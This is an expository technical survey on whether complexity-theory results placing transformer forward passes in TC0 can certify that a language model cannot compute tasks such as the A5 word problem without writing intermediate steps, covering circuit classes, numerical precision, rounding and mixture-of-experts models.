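# Can TC0 upper bounds certify what a model cannot compute in one forward pass?

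## What would a certificate of inability have to show?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs, has produced several theorems about what a transformer can compute in a single run. The best known is roughly that any problem a transformer of standard design can solve in one run belongs to TC0, the class of problems that shallow circuits of moderate size can solve. Many problems that people solve step by step seem to need deeper circuits. If they do, a model would have to write out intermediate steps to solve them, and a person could read those steps.

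An evaluator might try to use a TC0 upper bound, rather than test scores, to show that a model cannot do a particular computation without writing out steps. Such an argument would be a certificate of inability. It would start from the model's architecture and conclude that the model cannot do the computation, regardless of its training or prompt.

### Forward passes and written steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard description of how the model processes them. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, the model computes a score between each position and every position it may draw on (in a text generator, itself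 and those before it). The softmax function turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives a weighted average of information from the positions it draws on. In the second part, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to those probabilities.

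Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, and a longer prompt does not add any. Each layer can process all positions at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. In an 80-layer model, information goes through at most 80 layers in one pass, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

To produce text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. The tokens it writes before its answer are its chain of thought. Each takes one more forward pass, which can build on what the previous pass wrote. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a circuit that a longer input makes wider, but that only a token the model feeds back makes deeper. A model that answers with no chain of thought (no-CoT) has to compute the answer in one forward pass, or in the few it takes to print a short reply.

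### Circuits, and what a majority gate adds

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate combines input bits or bits from earlier gates, and the last gate gives the output. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way from the input bits to the last gate, counting that gate too. Depth corresponds to time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware. The fan-in of a gate is the number of inputs it takes.

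A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. The family has constant depth if the same limit on depth holds for every n, and polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

AC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit families can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates of any fan-in. It excludes parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of the n input bits are 1. A shallow circuit can compute parity with one AND gate for each odd pattern and an OR gate to join the results, but there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such patterns, about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that no constant-depth circuit family built from these gates can compute parity at polynomial size.

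With majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, a circuit can compute the parity of n bits at depth 4 for every n, and its size grows only in proportion to n. Adding the right number of constant 0s or 1s to a majority gate's inputs makes it test whether at least k of the n bits are 1, for any k. The circuit has n of these gates side by side, one for each k from 1 to n. Exactly k bits are 1 if "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and an OR of these exact-count tests over the odd values of k gives the parity. On the input 1011, the gates for 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the gate for 4 outputs 0, so exactly three bits are 1 and the parity is odd.

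TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added, so its circuits can count. A threshold gate is a neuron with an on-or-off output, and theorists proposed TC0 as a model of neural networks in the 1980s, as *Perfect diffusion is TC⁰* (2025) recounts. TC0 suits transformers because attention averages over many positions, which requires the kind of counting that AC0 circuits can't do.

### One recipe for every length

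So far, a circuit family can have an unrelated circuit for each input length, which leads to absurd results. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point to problems in which only the length of the input matters. For each length n, a designer can build the right answer into the circuit as a constant. The family then "solves" even problems that no algorithm can solve, such as whether the n-th computer program ever halts, although no general method exists for finding the constants.

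Complexity theorists therefore usually require a circuit family to be uniform, which means that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. In one common version, a machine with memory proportional to log n must be able to print the circuit for inputs of length n. Under a stricter version, DLOGTIME-uniformity, a machine must be able to answer any question about the circuit's gates and wires in time proportional to log n.

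A transformer resembles a uniform circuit family because it uses the same weights for inputs of every length, and only the number of positions changes. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) noted the resemblance but left open whether the transformers it studied fall into uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, then proved a uniform bound for a broader class of transformers. Some transformers that theorists construct on paper lack this resemblance because their weights depend on the input length. As Strobl and colleagues observe, developers would have to train a new model of this kind for each maximum length. A uniform bound makes a stronger certificate because uniform TC0 is smaller than nonuniform TC0, so placing a model inside it rules out more.

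Three larger classes complete the scale. Two of them, L and P, have definitions in terms of ordinary step-by-step computers.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR, NOT | add two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | multiply two n-bit numbers |
| NC1 | polynomial size, two-input gates, depth growing as log n | decide whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true |
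| L | memory growing as log n | decide whether a path joins two points of an undirected network |
| P | running time growing as a power of n | work out the output of a given circuit on a given input |

For uniform families, each class in the table contains the one above it. Only the first containment, of AC0 in TC0, is proved to be strict, since majority and parity are in TC0 but not in AC0. The remaining classes might be equal, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. Most theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, and most claims that "a transformer cannot do this in one pass" depend on that expectation. Long-open separations have begun to be proved, though. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P≠NP conjecture,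 on 23 November 2026. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and does not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

### The word problem

The standard candidate for a task beyond one forward pass is a word problem for a finite group. In algebra, a finite group is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of rearranging a row of objects. The word problem for a group is to find the product, in order, of a list of its elements, g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. This product is the single operation that has the same effect as the whole list.

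Take five objects in a row, A B C D E, and two operations. Operation x moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Operation y does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Carrying out x gives C A B D E, and then y gives C A E B D. In the opposite order, y gives A B E C D, and then x gives E A B C D. The two products differ, so a solver cannot merely count how often each operation occurs. (Mathematicians often write the later operation on the left. Language models usually receive the earlier one first, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes, and the example follows that order.)

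Both x and y belong to A5, the group of rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. It has 60 elements, so a blind guess at the product of a random list is right one time in 60. The word problem for A5 lies in NC1 because a circuit can multiply neighbouring elements in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. This takes six rounds for a list of 64 elements and ten for a list of 1,024. Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is also NC1-complete, so a TC0 family that solved it would yield TC0 families for everything in NC1.

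A5 is hard because it is "non-solvable", meaning that no chain of subgroups breaks it down into steps in which order stops mattering. It is the smallest such group, and Barrington's proof covers every finite group of this kind. Size alone does not make a group hard. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares A5 with two other groups of 60 elements. One of them is addition modulo 60, where the order of the list does not matter and a TC0 circuit can find the answer by counting.

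Some more concrete tasks have the same structure. Merrill and colleagues show that anyone who can follow a chess game from a list of start and target squares can also solve the word problem for all rearrangements of five objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for tracking five or more identical objects as they change places in a video.

### Three premises

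With these terms, a certificate is an argument with three premises:

1. Whatever its weights, the model's forward pass computes a function in some class C.
2. The task does not lie in C.
3. The inputs in question are ones on which that difference shows.

For C = TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal proved the first premise for transformers whose precision in bits is proportional to log n, and Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to much higher precision. The second premise, for the A5 word problem, is the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Together, the two premises imply that no transformer of this design, whatever its weights, computes the right product for every list of every length in a single pass.

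A TC0 upper bound does not by itself show that a model will fail a particular test. A model can get the product of two elements of A5 from a memorised table with 3,600 entries, and no theorem about growing input length rules this out. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results hold only for large enough inputs and that transformers may easily solve the same problems on small ones.

Another difficulty is that a task can be hard in the worst case but easy on almost all inputs. Suppose a task asks for the A5 product when the first half of the list is a single repeated element, and for the first element otherwise. It is as hard as the word problem in the worst case, but a model that always copied the first element would almost never be wrong on long random lists. For this reason, He and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task. A task is "inherently serial" if no shallow circuit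 family solves every input. It is "average-case serial" if every such family fails on at least some fixed fraction of the inputs once n is large, and "maximally serial" if none does noticeably better than guessing. Only the last two put a ceiling below 100 per cent on the accuracy an evaluator would measure, so the third premise has to establish one of them for the inputs actually in use.

A failed test shows only that one set of weights did not produce the answers under the prompts that were tried. Another prompt or further training might change the result, whereas a sound certificate would hold for every prompt and every set of weights.

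Transformers can fail to learn a function that they are able to express, such as parity. Parity is in TC0, and theorists have built transformers by hand that compute it. Yet in experiments that Strobl and colleagues cite, transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers could not fit even their training data on parity, and they attribute this to training rather than to a limit on what the architecture can express. An evaluator who relied only on these scores would have wrongly concluded that transformers cannot compute parity.

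A model's success is more informative than its failure. If a model solved the A5 word problem in one pass at lengths where it was certified unable to, at least one of the certificate's premises would be false. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using success as evidence about the complexity classes themselves: if a transformer trained on a problem that supposedly separates TC0 from NC1 generalised perfectly to harder instances, they would count that as evidence against the separation.

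## Why does a forward pass fit inside TC0, and at what numerical precision?

A forward pass consists of additions, multiplications, divisions, exponentials and square roots, in an order the architecture fixes. It fits inside TC0 because a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute each of these operations, even when it runs over the whole prompt, and a model performs only a fixed number of them in sequence. Chiang gives the most general version of the proof. How well the proof describes a real model depends largely on rounding.

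### Arithmetic at constant depth

A circuit can add two n-bit integers by working out every carry separately, rather than passing carries from digit to digit, which can take n steps. A carry enters a given place if some lower place has two 1s and every place in between has at least one 1. That condition is an OR of ANDs, so the circuit needs constant depth and no majority gates. Comparing two numbers and finding the largest of n numbers don't need them either.

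Adding n numbers (iterated addition) does need threshold gates. Adding in pairs would take log n rounds, so the depth would grow with n. One constant-depth method cuts each number into blocks of log n bits. With 1,024 numbers, each block has 10 bits, and the 1,024 pieces at each block position add up to less than 1,024 × 1,024 = 2²⁰, so their sum fits in 20 bits. The circuit finds each sum by counting, as in the parity circuit, except that a bit worth 8 enters each gate eight times. The block sums are 20 bits wide and start 10 bits apart, so each overlaps only its neighbours. The sums of the odd-numbered blocks can therefore be laid side by side to form one long number, and those of the even-numbered blocks to form another. One ordinary addition of these two numbers gives the total.

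Long multiplication adds n shifted copies of a number, so it reduces to iterated addition. Multiplying n numbers together is much harder, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved only in 2002 that uniform circuits can do it at constant depth. Division follows, because a circuit can scale x to lie between ½ and 1 and then approximate 1/x by adding powers of 1 − x. These results hold for integers whose length in bits is any fixed power of n.

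Integer division is among the hardest problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that a log-precision transformer's yes-or-no answer on any input equals one binary digit of the quotient of two integers that simple logical formulas produce from the input.

### Summing floating-point numbers

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which have the form m × 2ᵉ. The significand m holds the digits and the exponent e sets the scale. To add two of them, a circuit shifts one so that the exponents match, adds the significands and rounds the result to p bits. This method can fail when adding n numbers. Exponents in Chiang's definition can be as large as 2ᵖ, so writing all the numbers on a common scale could take exponentially many bits.

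Chiang solves this by sorting the numbers into groups. Two numbers belong to the same group if their exponents differ by less than 2p + log n, or if a chain of numbers with gaps smaller than that connects them. With 8-bit significands and 1,000 numbers, the limit is about 26, so numbers with exponents 0, 20 and 40 form one group, and a number with exponent 100 is in another. A group spans at most n(2p + log n) bits, which is polynomial, so the circuit can add its members exactly, as integers.

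The gaps between groups are so wide that the largest group total nearly always determines the answer, because the other totals together are too small to change the last digit kept after rounding. The exception is when the largest total lies exactly halfway between two floating-point numbers. The sign of the second-largest total then determines which way to round, so the circuit needs only these two totals.

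The circuit approximates exponentials and square roots with series cut off after a number of terms proportional to p. For eˣ, it writes x as k·ln 2 + r, with r between 0 and ln 2, adds up the terms rⁱ/i!, and multiplies by 2ᵏ, which only changes the exponent. For a square root, it first rescales the number to lie between ¼ and 1, where 60 terms are more than enough for 24 bits. Each power is an iterated multiplication and the series is an iterated addition, so more digits make the circuit larger but not deeper.

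### From operations to layers

These operations cover everything in a layer:

- An attention score needs products and a sum.
- Softmax needs an exponential for each score, a sum over n positions and a division.
- The weighted average needs n products and another sum.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector so that its entries have a set mean and spread, needs averages, a square root and a division.
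- The feed-forward network needs products, sums and a comparison of each entry with zero.

The circuit repeats these parts in parallel for every position and every pair of positions. If one layer has depth D, 80 layers have depth 80D, whatever the length of the prompt.

Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier proof for log precision simplifies the problem by assuming that the whole vector at a position fits in c·log n bits, for some constant c. The vector then has at most nᶜ possible values, so a depth-3 circuit can compute any function of it from a table, with one AND gate for each possible value and OR gates to combine the results. Only the sums over positions need majority gates. If each sum takes depth s, a transformer with d layers takes depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, or 723 + 160s for 80 layers.

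The table lets this proof cover any rule for scoring pairs of positions and any feed-forward network. But the table is enormous for a real model, because a vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Chiang's circuits do the arithmetic directly, so they don't need this table.

Both proofs require a fixed number of layers, so they don't cover a model that repeats its layers more often on longer inputs. They also apply to the probabilities the forward pass outputs, before any sampling.

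### What the proofs assume about attention and numbers

Theorists first studied a simpler kind of attention called hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. Hahn showed in 2020 that hard-attention transformers cannot compute parity. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) then placed them in AC0, whatever numbers they compute with.

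Hard attention is weak because little information reaches any one position. With one attention head per layer, a vector depends on at most two input tokens after the first layer, four after the second and 2ᴸ after L layers. For fixed L, the number of possible vectors is therefore polynomial in the input length n. A circuit can label each vector with O(log n) bits, and it can find the highest score without counting. If the model averages over all positions that tie for the highest score, it can compute majority, which AC0 circuits cannot. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* gave the TC0 bound for that case.

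At the other extreme, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that a transformer can carry out any computation a computer can if it has unlimited precision and unlimited decoding, meaning it can feed its output back in any number of times. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can do the same with log precision if they can write any number of tokens. Repeated decoding is therefore enough to take a model out of TC0, even without unlimited precision.

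*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the arithmetic more realistic by rounding after every addition. The table compares these results.

| Result | Attention | Numbers | Uniform circuits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn (2020); Hao and colleagues | hard, one position | any | no | AC0 |
| *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* | average over ties | log n bits | no | TC0 |
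| Merrill and Sabharwal | softmax and others | log n bits | yes | TC0 |
| Chiang | average over ties | exact fractions, no layer normalisation | yes | TC0 |
| Chiang | softmax | polynomially many bits | yes | TC0 |
| Chiang | softmax | any, if the output error is exponentially small | yes | TC0 |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | constant number of bits, rounding after each addition | no | AC0 |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | log n bits without an exponent, rounding after each addition | no | TC0 |
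| *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* | average over ties | unlimited, with unlimited decoding | not applicable | everything computable |

Chiang's result on output error does the most to generalize the bound, because it also covers transformers that compute with exact real numbers, as long as their yes and no answers differ by more than an exponentially small margin. Increasing numerical precision is therefore not a practical way to exceed TC0. Chiang concedes that these levels of precision are far beyond what anyone could compute with.

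### How many bits an average takes

Suppose a model averages n values, each 0 or 1. The result is k/n, where k is the number of 1s, so there are n + 1 possible results. Telling them apart takes about log n bits, or 10 bits for 1,000 positions and 20 bits for a million. Log precision is therefore roughly the minimum needed to store a count over the whole prompt in a single number. The 16-bit and 32-bit formats in common use are about this size for current prompts.

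Attention weights need fewer bits. A position that attends equally to n positions gives each the weight 1/n, and an exponent of about log log n bits can represent a number that small. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with fewer bits, the weights round to zero. They estimate that the longest input over which a model can spread its attention evenly is more than 10⁴⁰ tokens in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits), about 10⁸ in float16, and about 2,048 in an 8-bit format.

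Li and colleagues argue that Llama 2, an open model from Meta that uses bfloat16, cannot average uniformly over 257 tokens, although it accepts 4,096. Bfloat16 has an 8-bit significand, so it cannot represent any number between 256 and 258. Their result is compatible with the previous calculation, though the two seem to conflict, because a weight can be well above zero and still be slightly wrong, which can make a count inexact.

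In bfloat16, a running total that grows by 1 at a time stops at 256, because 256 + 1 lies halfway between the representable values 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. In float32, which has a 24-bit significand, the total stops at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216.

*On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) derives length limits for transformers that add from left to right and have no information about position. It considers functions for which reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. If the number format stores p bits after the leading 1, these transformers can compute every such function for inputs up to length 6 × 2ᵖ − 2. From length 9 × 2ᵖ on, they cannot compute some of these functions, because moving the boundary between two long runs of identical tokens no longer changes any sum. The last two columns below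 give both limits for common formats.

| Format | Bits in significand | Running count stops at | All such functions possible up to | Some impossible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 50,331,646 | 75,497,472 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 | 6,142 | 9,216 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 766 | 1,152 |
| 8-bit float, E4M3 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 72 |
| 8-bit float, E5M2 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 36 |

The possible lengths exceed the running counts because a model can keep its totals distinct for longer by adding a number slightly larger than 1 each time. It can also infer the count of one kind of token from the counts of the others.

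These limits on low-precision models depend heavily on the missing position information. Park and colleagues show that the limits disappear if each token's vector has an extra entry with a different number for each position. The transformer can then compute any function of its input, though their construction uses a huge network. Real models have position information, so a counter that gets stuck does not prove that the task is impossible for them.

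Hardware matrix units commonly multiply 16-bit or 8-bit numbers but add the products in a 32-bit accumulator, and round only the finished sum to the smaller format. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) note in *Every Bit Counts* that many quantisation schemes, which convert a model to fewer bits, likewise store values at low precision but calculate at regular precision. An accumulator with a 24-bit significand can count exactly over a prompt of a million tokens.

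The sum still loses some digits when it leaves the accumulator. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 can represent only every fourth integer, so a stored count of about 1,000 can be off by 2, and it no longer shows whether the true count was odd or even. But a model has thousands of entries at each position, and another entry could hold the difference between the count and some reference value. To certify a limit on counting, an evaluator would need to know the formats of the weights and the accumulator, and the order of addition.

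### Rounding after every addition

The TC0 proofs for floating-point numbers add all n numbers in a sum exactly, then round once. Li and colleagues object that computers round after each addition. The result then depends on the order of the numbers, as *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) also stresses. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 + 1 added from left to right gives 256, while 1 + 1 + 256 gives 258.

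This undermines the proof, because the circuit for iterated addition relies on regrouping the numbers freely. With rounding at each step, a sum becomes a chain of n operations, each of which needs the previous result. Constant-depth circuits cannot compute such chains in general.

Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a small machine that reads one number at a time. They prove that AC0 circuits can simulate this machine when the number format has a constant number of bits, because addition preserves order even after rounding. If a is less than b, then the rounded value of a + y is never greater than that of b + y. A machine that tracks parity needs an input that swaps two states, which no order-preserving step can do.

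The depth of these circuits grows with the number of values in the format, so the argument fails when the number of bits grows with n. Li and colleagues prove separately that the forward pass stays in TC0 with log n bits in fixed-point formats, which have no exponent. Recent theory often uses such formats. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), for example, uses one and rounds after every step. Li and colleagues leave open whether the forward pass stays in TC0 for log n bits with an exponent. They also leave open what happens when the additions form a tree instead of a chain, as they often do on parallel hardware.

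For a model that rounds floating-point sums from left to right at log precision, membership in TC0 is open, but a weaker bound holds. A machine with memory proportional to log n can track the running total through a fixed number of layers, so the forward pass lies in L. L contains NC1, which includes the A5 word problem, the standard candidate for a problem outside TC0. The known theorems therefore do not rule out that such a model solves this problem in one forward pass, even if TC0 and NC1 differ.

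*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) argues that models do not rely on rounding in this way, because developers routinely train them at higher precision and then quantise them without a catastrophic loss of accuracy. If a model depended on particular rounding errors, changing the number format should destroy its ability. This is good evidence about trained models, but a certificate covers all possible weights, and Park and colleagues show that some weights do rely on rounding. Because the result of rounded addition depends on the order of the terms, their transformers can recover the order of distinct tokens, apart from the first two, without position information.

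Quantisation can remove abilities. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that for every p there is a task that a one-layer transformer can do with p bits of fixed-point precision but cannot do with p − 1, whatever its weights. The task is to check whether two bit strings are equal. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture and holds at a definite size, so it is much closer to a usable certificate than a statement about growing n. But it covers only one layer, and they say that even two-layer transformers appear far beyond current techniques.

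### Does the AC0 bound predict anything in practice?

Li and colleagues' AC0 bound for constant precision is attractive because every deployed model uses a fixed number format and parity is known to lie outside AC0. For parity, a certificate's second premise, that the task lies outside the class, would then be a theorem instead of a conjecture. Accordingly, He and colleagues define "shallow" as AC0 when precision is constant and as TC0 when it is logarithmic. Under these definitions, parity is inherently serial only at constant precision.

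Experiments suggest that such bounds poorly predict what transformers can do on inputs of ordinary length. Transformers with constant precision provably cannot recognise the set of all strings made of m copies of a followed by m copies of b. Yet Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained transformers have learned a harder version with three letters. They explain that the limit applies only to inputs longer than 2 to the power 2ᵖ tokens, where p is the number of bits. Even for p = 8 that is about 10⁷⁷ tokens, although the limit applies at much shorter lengths in formats that give few of their bits to the exponent.

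The theorem about parity has the same weakness. Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of depth d made of AND, OR and NOT gates needs roughly 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits. For a million bits, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gates at depth 3, but at depth 100 the exponent falls to about 1.15, so the theorem rules out nothing. An exponent of 1,000 at depth 100 would require an input of about 10²⁹⁷ bits. The circuit for an 80-layer model is deeper than 100 because each layer takes several steps, and the circuits for rounded sums add further depth.

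So we can't use the AC0 bound to predict whether a model can compute parity at any context length in use. If a model fails at parity on a few dozen bits, the cause must be its training, its size or the details of its arithmetic. For most purposes, log precision is the better idealisation of current hardware, even though its precision grows with n and a real model's does not. It allows a model to average over its whole context, which real models can approximately do.

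### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which does not appear in the original proofs. In these models, a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector and picks the K experts with the highest scores.

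Choosing between experts leaves the TC0 bound intact because the choice depends only on the vector at one position, and Merrill and Sabharwal's table argument covers any function of that vector. In Chiang's version, the circuit can run all the experts in parallel, compare their scores and multiply the outputs of the unchosen experts by zero, which adds constant depth per layer.

*Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* proposes choosing experts over the whole sequence, so that one token's experts can depend on the scores of other tokens. A threshold circuit can do this too, by counting how many other scores are higher than each score and keeping the score if the count is small enough. It can also use counting to limit the number of tokens that each expert accepts.

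Chiang's result for exact real numbers is the only one that doesn't carry over directly to mixture-of-experts models. Its proof relies on small errors staying small from one operation to the next, but when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the router picks, and the output can change a great deal. The result for polynomially many bits does not have this problem, and it covers far more precision than any real model uses.

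Routing does not seem to give a model longer chains of computation either. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calculated the longest chain of dependent operations for a mixture-of-experts model with 28 layers and 91 billion parameters as 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model without experts. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of routing alone.

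## Which computations are proved, or only believed, to lie outside TC0?

A certificate's second premise is that the task lies outside TC0. Theorists have proved this for some very hard tasks, though only for uniform circuits. For every task solvable in polynomial time, including the A5 word problem, the premise depends on a conjecture. Many other tasks that people do one step at a time are inside TC0.

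| Task | Position | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent of a matrix | outside uniform TC0 | none |
| Planning with yes-or-no facts, and other PSPACE-complete problems | outside uniform TC0 | none |
| Word problem for A5 | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Value of a Boolean formula | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Path between two points of an undirected network | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ L |
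| Linear equations Ax = b | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ L |
| Linear equations Ax = b with no negative entries in x | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ P |
| Horn satisfiability | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ P |
| Circuit value | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ P |
| Whether a given grammar generates a given string | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ P |
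| Boolean satisfiability | outside if the assumption holds | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Iterated squaring modulo N | outside if the assumption holds | repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut |
| Addition of two numbers | inside, and in AC0 | none |
| Parity, sorting, division, product of n integers | inside | none |
| Balanced brackets | inside | none |
| Word problem for any solvable group | inside | none |

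### The unconditional results

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory growing as a power of n, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it. One example is planning. Given a list of facts, a goal and a set of actions, each of which requires some facts to hold and changes others, the problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. If 30 facts act as the digits of a binary counter, reaching the goal can take more than a billion actions.

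PSPACE-complete problems are provably outside uniform TC0. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. If uniform TC0 contained a PSPACE-complete problem, all of PSPACE would fit inside L. That would contradict the space hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that machines with much more memory can solve strictly more problems. The theorem holds because a machine with more memory can simulate each smaller machine on that machine's own description and give the opposite answer, so no smaller machine computes the same function.

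The permanent of a matrix is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d it is ad + bc. When the entries are 0s and 1s, it counts the ways to give n workers one job each from the jobs they can do. Allender proved in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it. The idea is to suppose that they can and derive a contradiction:

1. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. That kind of counting would then be in TC0, and so in P. Nesting such counts a fixed number of times would stay in P too.
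2. Every problem in P would also have uniform TC0 circuits, because counting solutions is at least as hard as anything in P.
3. A TC0 circuit is itself a fixed number of nested counts. Scaled up to exponential size, step 2 would turn every problem solvable in exponential time into a fixed number of nested counts of the kind in step 1.
4. Exponential time would therefore collapse to polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

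Step 3 requires the stricter kind of uniformity because its circuits are exponentially large and a machine must be able to look up any gate in polynomial time. Chiang's version of the transformer bound meets this requirement, but a version that only requires a log-memory machine to print the circuits does not.

These results are less useful to an evaluator than they seem because they assume one procedure for every input length, and prompts can break that assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that correctly evaluates any TC0 circuit written out in its prompt. If the evaluator allows a different prompt for each input length, that transformer can therefore compute anything in nonuniform TC0. Nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in exponential time lies outside nonuniform TC0. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, treats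 such a proof as a goal for future work.

Writing out steps does not seem to help with these tasks either. A model that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems in P, and theorists expect the permanent and the PSPACE-complete problems to lie outside P. Ryser's formula, the standard exact method for the permanent, takes more than 2ⁿ steps, or over 10¹⁵ for a 50 × 50 matrix. To show that a model needs its chain of thought, an evaluator has to choose a task that the chain makes possible, and every such task is in the conditional part of the table.

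### Serial-looking tasks inside TC0

A threshold circuit can sort a list by comparing every pair of items at once, whereas people usually move items one after another. For each item, the circuit counts how many others are smaller. That count gives the item's place in the sorted list, with ties going to the earlier item. Sorting 1,000 numbers this way takes 499,500 comparisons, but the circuit has the same depth as for ten numbers.

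A TC0 circuit can also use counting to check whether brackets are balanced. With one kind of bracket, a string is balanced if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the totals are equal. With several kinds, each closing bracket must also have the same type as the nearest earlier opening bracket at its nesting level. The circuit finds all the levels in parallel.

The word problem for a solvable group takes a fixed number of rounds of counting. For example, a triangular tile fits into a triangular hole in six ways. A rotation r turns the tile by a third, and a flip f turns it over. Flipping reverses the effect of later rotations, so f followed by r equals r⁻¹ followed by f. To find the result of the list r, f, r, r, f, a circuit first counts the flips before each rotation. The first rotation has none before it and contributes +1, while the other two have one each and contribute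 −1. A second round adds these contributions to get −1. The number of flips is even, so the tile ends face up, a third of a turn backwards. The same two rounds are enough for a list of any length.

The 24 rearrangements of four objects take three layers of this kind. The method fails with five objects because A5 doesn't break into layers. The product of n integers is in TC0, but the product of n matrices of size 5 × 5 can encode the A5 word problem, since each rearrangement of five objects corresponds to a matrix.

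### Claims that go further than the theorem

Multi-digit addition is in AC0, which TC0 contains, so neither an AC0 nor a TC0 upper bound rules it out. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey from Oracle, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) correctly place fixed-depth transformers that write no intermediate steps in "uniform TC0 or below", but this does not support their claim that these models "cannot, for instance, compute multi-digit addition".

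In 57,486 + 42,519, the units add up to 15 and every other column adds up to 9, so one carry runs through the whole number and the answer is 100,005. A person passes the carry along column by column, but the constant-depth circuit for addition works out every carry at the same time.

The same sentence in the survey says that these transformers cannot recognise nested formal languages or resolve long-range dependencies. But balanced brackets form a nested language that is in TC0. Other nested languages, such as the set of Boolean formulas that evaluate to true, are outside TC0 only if TC0 and NC1 differ. The TC0 bound also places no limit on the distance between dependent positions, and attention can connect any two positions within one layer.

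Yuan and colleagues also say that finite-precision transformers struggle to represent parity and majority, but their own definition of TC0 includes majority gates, so TC0 contains both functions. The limit does hold for the hard-attention models they mention next, because those models lie in AC0. They also cite experiments in which trained transformers failed on additions longer than those in their training data. Those failures are evidence about what the models learned, and an evaluator should not present them as consequences of circuit theory.

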